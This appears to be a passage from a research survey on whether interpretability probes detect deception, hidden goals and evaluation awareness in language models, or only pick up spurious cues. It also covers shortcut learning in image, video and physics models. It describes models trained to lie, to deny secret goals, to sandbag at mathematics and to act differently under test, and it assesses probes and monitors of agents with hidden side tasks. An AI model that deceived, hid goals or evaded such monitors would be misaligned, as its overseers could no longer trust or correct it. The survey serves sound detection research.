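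Jayabahu compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. The table gives the final-layer probes' AUROC for predicting the truth on held-out rival trials. "Rewarded" models learned the game by trial and error with rewards, and "instructed" models received a prompt to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
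|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives all rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives all rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two rows show that identical labels leave a probe's behaviour on rival trials undetermined, so the probe does not have to invert. The final column shows that the truth remained decodable in every case, including in the Gemma model that always deceived rivals. But training on both kinds of trial also doubled the number of examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

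The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 in this version and later reached 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading a result the model had computed. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, so it does not reproduce the table's most striking row.

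Retraining a probe for each condition can cause similar confusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a fresh probe on each prompt's ally trials. On rival trials, these probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe, trained under a different prompt, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 across all 14. Under one prompt, the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on held-out ally trials. Someone who saw only the fresh probes' scores might have concluded that some prompts make the model hide the truth.

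### Instructed and spontaneous lies

A common way to train a deception probe is to show a model the same factual statements both after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and to label each example by the instruction given. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the next largest factor, the layer, explained 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

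With the usual instructions, the probe scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the usual instructions averaged 0.689, and the best instructions for each dataset averaged 0.797. The researchers chose the best instructions after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper bound on what to expect. Perfect aliasing could produce a score like 0.374, but Jayabahu does not claim that it did.

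Pooling different kinds of lie can hide a detector's failure on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. Only 9% of the smaller model's false responses and 4% of the larger model's were spontaneous. The rest followed an instruction to deceive. On spontaneous falsehoods alone, two versions of the detector scored 0.61 and 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.72 and 0.53 on the larger one. The pooled scores therefore mostly reflect performance on instructed lies. The detector may be responding to the instruction, or instructed lies may be more blatant and so easier to detect.

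### Beliefs that the transcript does not reveal

The most favourable evidence comes from *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues. They distinguish *contextual* falsehoods, which contradict something stated earlier in the transcript, from *introspective* ones, which a reader can identify only by knowing what the model believes. They collected 163,016 transcripts labelled for contextual falsehoods, trained probes on about 153,000 of them, and tested the probes on introspective falsehoods.

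The training data separates several cues from the label. Many transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The initial answer may be honest or deceptive and the reply "Yes" or "No", in all four combinations. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, so neither the word nor the earlier lie is enough to determine the label. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. Some of their probes are more complex than a linear probe, including the "axial" probe, a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and tokens.

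One test of introspective falsehoods used multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten neutral runs. The model was then given an answer key as a hint toward a different answer, and asked whether it would have answered the same without the key. The axial probe separated honest from dishonest replies almost perfectly in all but the smaller models. But the switched answers are also the ones that match the hint, so a probe might be detecting agreement with the hint rather than dishonesty.

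The tests of hidden goals are harder to explain away. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained further to pursue a secret goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two versions denied the same goal, which only one of them had. The transcripts had the same structure, but the axial probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

The wording cannot explain this result, but the two versions have different weights, and the extra training might have changed the activations in ways unrelated to lying. The researchers also compared each version's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it does not have. This comparison keeps the weights fixed but changes the goal under discussion. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a version that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

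A probe could pass both comparisons by detecting that the conversation concerns a subject from the extra training. One version of the model can be used to check this, because it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For a free user, it behaves like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users, each at a threshold that flags 2% of honest answers. The goal and the weights are the same in both cases, so familiarity with the subject is not enough to set off the probe.

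Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character facing free users does not believe it has the goal. This differs from the definition based on default belief, which gives a model one set of beliefs whatever role it plays. They explain the mathematics version similarly: its denials may be sincere until something reminds it of its behaviour. When the context included an example of that behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This is reasonable support, but if researchers may respond to a probe's failure by revising their view of what the model believes, they need evidence about belief that does not come from the probe.

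Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully worked about as well as the axial probe. Comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The probes were also useful for monitoring AI agents that pursue a hidden side task. On two sets of simulated tasks, their best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. Detecting the presence of a secret instruction would not have been enough to achieve these scores, because the steps an agent took before starting the side task counted as innocent.

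### Evaluation, format or source?

Researchers want to know whether a model can recognise an evaluation, because safety results would be misleading if the model behaved differently during tests. The usual probe compares activations on benchmark questions with activations on ordinary user prompts. Benchmark questions have a distinctive format, often with lettered options, so the probe could be tracking format rather than whether the model recognises an evaluation.

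*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) used four sets of prompts to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The evaluation prompts were standard benchmark questions and the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning dataset. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and were either unchanged or rewritten as benchmark questions by another language model. The table gives the share of each set that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation.

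| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The top row is strong evidence that the standard probe detects format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe is responding to layout rather than style.

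In the bottom row, format no longer predicts the label, but the source dataset still predicts it perfectly. All the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, all the evaluation prompts come from other datasets, and the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. A probe that recognised the datasets would therefore produce the same row, which Devbunova takes as a sign that a probe can learn to recognise evaluation. The score of 100% on dialogue openings makes dataset recognition more likely, because the first line of a conversation gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. The rewritten prompts also carry another cue, the style of the model that rewrote them. Having the same model rewrite the real benchmark questions too would remove that cue.

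Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks that were not in the training data. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation, so the probe trained on all four sets did not transfer to these benchmarks. This does not show that the model fails to recognise evaluations in general, because the prompts read like ordinary, if harmful, requests.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) advises researchers to report a probe's score for predicting the source dataset alongside its score for the intended property. If the two scores are equal, the probe may be detecting the source. In the four-set design, the scores have to be equal for any probe that distinguishes ShareGPT from everything else, so only prompts from new sources can show whether the probe detects the source or the property.

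In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four sets to test models' own judgements. The best model's AUROC was only 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, largely because it judged prompts by their format. In another experiment, they paraphrased questions from a dataset about whether a model is under test or in deployment. This sharply reduced some models' accuracy, while probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers conclude that the models have an internal signal for evaluation that does not depend on format.

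That conclusion is doubtful because the dataset contrasts multiple-choice questions about the model's situation with real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier that only counts words separates the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Paraphrasing changes some of the words but not the topic, so a probe could keep its score by tracking the topic. In their study, Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B along an evaluation direction at three layers. This changed the model's judgements about being tested and how often it complied with harmful requests, while steering along random directions did not. The result is more direct evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction encodes evaluation.

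### Pairs that differ only in who is asking

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and differ only in wording, such as whether they say the model is talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The probe therefore can't use the task's format or source to identify the evaluation prompt.

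At the best layer, the probe separated evaluation from deployment with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. However, the evaluation test prompts came from MASK and the deployment ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so the two sets also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the matched training pairs make it unlikely that such differences dominate the probe. Matching keeps the probe from learning those differences during training, but its direction may still happen to align with them in the test prompts. The AUROC also fell below chance at some layers, especially in the Olmo models, so the best layer's score overstates how well the probe works across layers.

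The probe's readings were only weakly related to what the models wrote. A judge rated how much each response showed awareness of a test, and the readings' rank correlation with those ratings stayed below 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. Steering towards the evaluation side did make some models mention tests more often. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B but only about 0.2 in the larger Olmo model.

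The wording of the pairs also matters. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of describing ordinary use and put the same tasks in all 36 combinations. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. If every wording expressed the same concept and the model represented it in one direction, the directions from different wordings should have been much closer.

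The wording also determined whether larger models appeared more aware of evaluation. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was 0.94 with one wording, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Studies in this field usually score a probe by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one of 0.8. This hides inversions (AUROCs below 0.5), which are often the clearest sign of a rival cue. It can also produce high scores by chance. When Noël used randomly scrambled labels to rebuild the directions from one published study, they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

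Devbunova varied the format but trained on sources that revealed the label, while Heidari and colleagues trained on matched pairs but tested on sources that revealed it. A stronger test would train a probe on matched pairs with many wordings, freeze it, and apply it to new tasks that are worded identically in both conditions. Only the surrounding context would change, for example from a message that a grader will read the answer to one that a customer will. Some contexts should imply a test without words such as "evaluation", because a probe trained on explicit announcements may have learned only to detect the announcement.

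## Which cue a model comes to rely on, and what repairs hold

The probes for lying and evaluation learned whatever cue their training examples tied to the label. When several cues fit the labels, a network also learns some more readily than others. Researchers have studied this by building training data in which they control how often each cue agrees with the label and how hard each cue is to compute.

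### A less reliable cue can win

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard cue, which depended on how inputs combined and required several layers. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy cue's match rate varied from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance on one cue, the researchers made the other uninformative. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time, less often than the hard cue. The network had only 256 training examples, and more data might have shifted it towards the hard cue.

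They also trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture. Probes of the untrained networks had given the same order, so testing a network before training can help predict which cue it will use. Shape ranked above texture here, unlike in the cat-and-elephant images.

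Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave the two influences names. *Predictivity* is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. Their artificial inputs had the form

**x** = α₁*z*₁**w**₁ + α₂*z*₂**w**₂

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the values of the two cues, **w**₁ and **w**₂ are random directions, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly each cue appears in the input. Even an ideal classifier would use both cues, so the researchers measured how far a network's reliance on the more available cue exceeded the ideal classifier's.

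When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When that cue was amplified enough, they relied on it more even if it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

In a mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ. Here α is the cue's amplification, and μ is the distance from a class's average to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less accurate cue once that cue's amplification is more than 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times the other's. The analysis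 relies on several approximations and predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

Hermann and colleagues found a similar bias in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity could justify. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour improved accuracy on conflict images.

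Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a cue's availability rises with the cue's correlation with the label. The measure can also miss a misleading cue that the network learns later than another cue.

### Feature strength

Experiments in 2026 with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, extended this work to text. The experimenters trained classifiers on data in which two features always occurred together. For example, one classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

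The experimenters tested 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a number, its *strength*. The difference between two strengths predicts how firmly a classifier will follow one feature over the other. The strengths correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow in pairs left out of the calculation 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier for any of them is especially likely to learn something else. AI agents ran most of these experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the individual results deserve some caution.

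For probes, strength closely followed how far a feature moves the average activations, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that one feature shifts the activations by **a** or −**a** and another shifts them by **b** or −**b**, and that the two always agree in training. A probe that points along the difference between the two class averages has the direction **a** + **b**. When the features conflict, its score is

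(**a** − **b**)·(**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

so the probe follows the feature with the larger shift. If the shifts are perpendicular, the first feature's cue weight is |**a**|²/(|**a**|² + |**b**|²). A feature that moves the activations three times as far as its rival therefore has a cue weight of 0.9.

Fine-tuned models followed this rule less closely. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also made most of them rely more on that feature, but it barely affected the probes.

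### Why easy features take up more of the activations

A feature can shift a network's activations more than another feature does without the network depending on it more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to report two unrelated features of a 32-digit binary string through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other digits were ones. The network learned both perfectly, and both had the same role, each determining one output.

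In the layer before the output, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). A plot of the two main dimensions of variation shows two clusters separated by the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

One reason is that the network learns the easy feature first, almost at once, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

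Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "either but not both", or check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different activations, so a regression on the final feature may miss signal spread over intermediate steps. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

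If a probe is trained on data in which the two features agree, its output would depend almost entirely on the easy feature, even though the network computes both equally well. For features like these, the variance explained is proportional to the squared shift. With 50% of the variance explained by the easy feature and 5% by the other, the formula above gives the easy feature a cue weight of 50/55, or 0.91.

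### Moving balls

Physical quantities such as speed also compete with visible properties as cues. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video-generation models on videos of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. A model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

For motion at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the range of speeds and sizes in its training data. This was close to the 0.010 error of the method used to measure velocity from video. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, and neither larger models nor up to 100 times as much data consistently reduced it.

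The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions might make a slow ball reverse direction. To find out what determines similarity, the researchers made properties conflict. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a red square into a ball, keeping its colour but changing its shape. In tests on pairs of properties, colour was the most likely to survive a conflict, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

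Models also relied more on colour than shape in Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. Differences in colour and speed have no common scale, so velocity might have ranked higher if the differences in speed had been larger.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked whether video models encode physical information that their output does not reveal. They ran three pretrained models backwards from real videos to noise and trained probes on the activations. Probes on the best model, WAN-1.3B, distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones with 81.27% average accuracy. Probes on the compressed videos that the models take as input scored 50%, which is chance. On the falling-ball videos from the earlier study, linear probes recovered a ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with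 an *R*² of 0.88 to 1.00.

These models differ from those in the earlier study, and they received the whole video, so the results don't show that the earlier models also encoded velocity but failed to use it. A ball's horizontal speed is the distance it covers divided by the time, so a probe could recover the starting speed from the ball's first and last positions. Videos in which the ball bounces off a wall would make the last position a misleading cue.

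Interventions did not settle whether the models use the decoded signal. In WAN-1.3B, adding noise to the early layers affected the plausibility of the generated videos most, but the probes worked best in much later layers. Noise in an early layer also disturbs every later one, so this mismatch is weak evidence that the later signal is unimportant. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

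### Orbits without the force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a sun of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *G* is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions implied. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got a different law each time. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and did not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law in every sample.

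The comparison may be unfair to the transformer. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contain little information about *m*₁, which the comparison model received directly. Acceleration would be a fairer target because it depends only on the sun's mass and the distance, both of which affect the orbit.

Vafa and colleagues also used a more general test. They trained the model further on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, then compared its predictions across orbits. Orbits with similar values of these quantities should have received similar predictions, but often did not. This result does not depend on whether the model can recover one particular formula, though some of the functions may still have involved the planets' masses.

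The same study found a clearer substitute for the intended quantity in the board game Othello. The researchers took models trained to predict legal moves and trained them further to report the whole board. The models often made mistakes, but the boards they reported frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The models had apparently kept enough information to choose a legal move but not enough to reconstruct the position.

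### Underweighted or absent?

A model that follows the wrong cue may encode the quantity but give it too little weight, or it may not encode it at all. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that many apparent failures to learn are due to underweighting. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of pictures. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and on the worse of the two bird types on a plain grey background.

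| Background matches bird in training | Original backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The background badly misled the network in the bottom row, but once the background was removed, that network recognised the birds about as well as the others did. However, it had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied many of the features it needed.

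Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a harder test without relying on pretraining. Each picture had an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, above a harder one, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network followed the digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst combination of conflicting halves. They then fitted a new last layer on pictures in which all combinations were equally common, and froze the rest of the network. This recovered high accuracy for coats and dresses but worked much less well for cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart.

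When the digit agreed with the other half in 99% rather than 100% of training pictures, the new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy even for cars and trucks. A few counterexamples during training were apparently enough for the network to encode the harder feature.

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary strings, by contrast, probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so a poor last layer does not fully explain why the network failed to use the feature.

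### What happens when the correlation changes

Suppose that a cue agrees with the label in 95% of training examples and that two models both follow only the cue. One of them also encodes the quantity, well enough for a new last layer to get 90% of answers right whatever the cue indicates. The other does not encode it. Refitting each model's last layer on decorrelated data gives these accuracies:

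| Model | Cue agrees in 95% of cases | In 50% | In 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, before refitting | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Quantity encoded, after refitting | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Quantity absent, after refitting | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Refitting can distinguish the two models, but the original answers cannot, whether the correlation holds, vanishes or reverses. However, the repaired model is less accurate than the original wherever the cue still agrees in more than 90% of cases. Most real models give the quantity at least some weight, so their accuracy falls less steeply than in the top row.

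The cue and the quantity must be uncorrelated in the data used to refit the layer, as in the data for a probe, because a layer fitted to conflict examples could learn to use the cue in reverse.

An untrained network is a useful baseline for this diagnosis too, and a network trained without the misleading cue shows how much accuracy is possible. A nonlinear readout can find a quantity that a linear one misses. Removing the cue is quicker but less reliable, because its absence can also be informative. Kirichenko and colleagues note that a blank space may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

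### Which repairs work

If a network encodes the quantity but underweights it, refitting the last layer takes little compute and often works. It matched or outperformed the best methods of its time on standard image benchmarks. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* also uses refitting to compare how much information about the intended feature different training methods leave in a network.

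Refitting the last layer may not remove a cue's influence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to misleading correlations. Refitting also requires data in which the correlation is broken, so the researcher has to know which cue to balance.

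Some of the earlier repairs fit the same scheme. The write-back for depth order strengthens a signal the model already encodes, so it cannot supply a missing one. Stylised pictures change a network's training data, while forced-opposite answers change only the probe's training data.

If the model does not encode the quantity, it needs training data in which the cue does not track that quantity. More varied data helped the video models, for example. Kang and colleagues trained them on scenes with four of eight types of object and tested them on combinations they had not seen. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%. The number of videos also rose tenfold, so the extra variety may not explain all of the improvement.

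In a more targeted repair, the feature-strength experimenters added one of the two conflict combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. For example, if the classifier was trained on Spanish code and English prose, they could add English code and test on Spanish prose. This worked for 69% of feature pairs. It usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.
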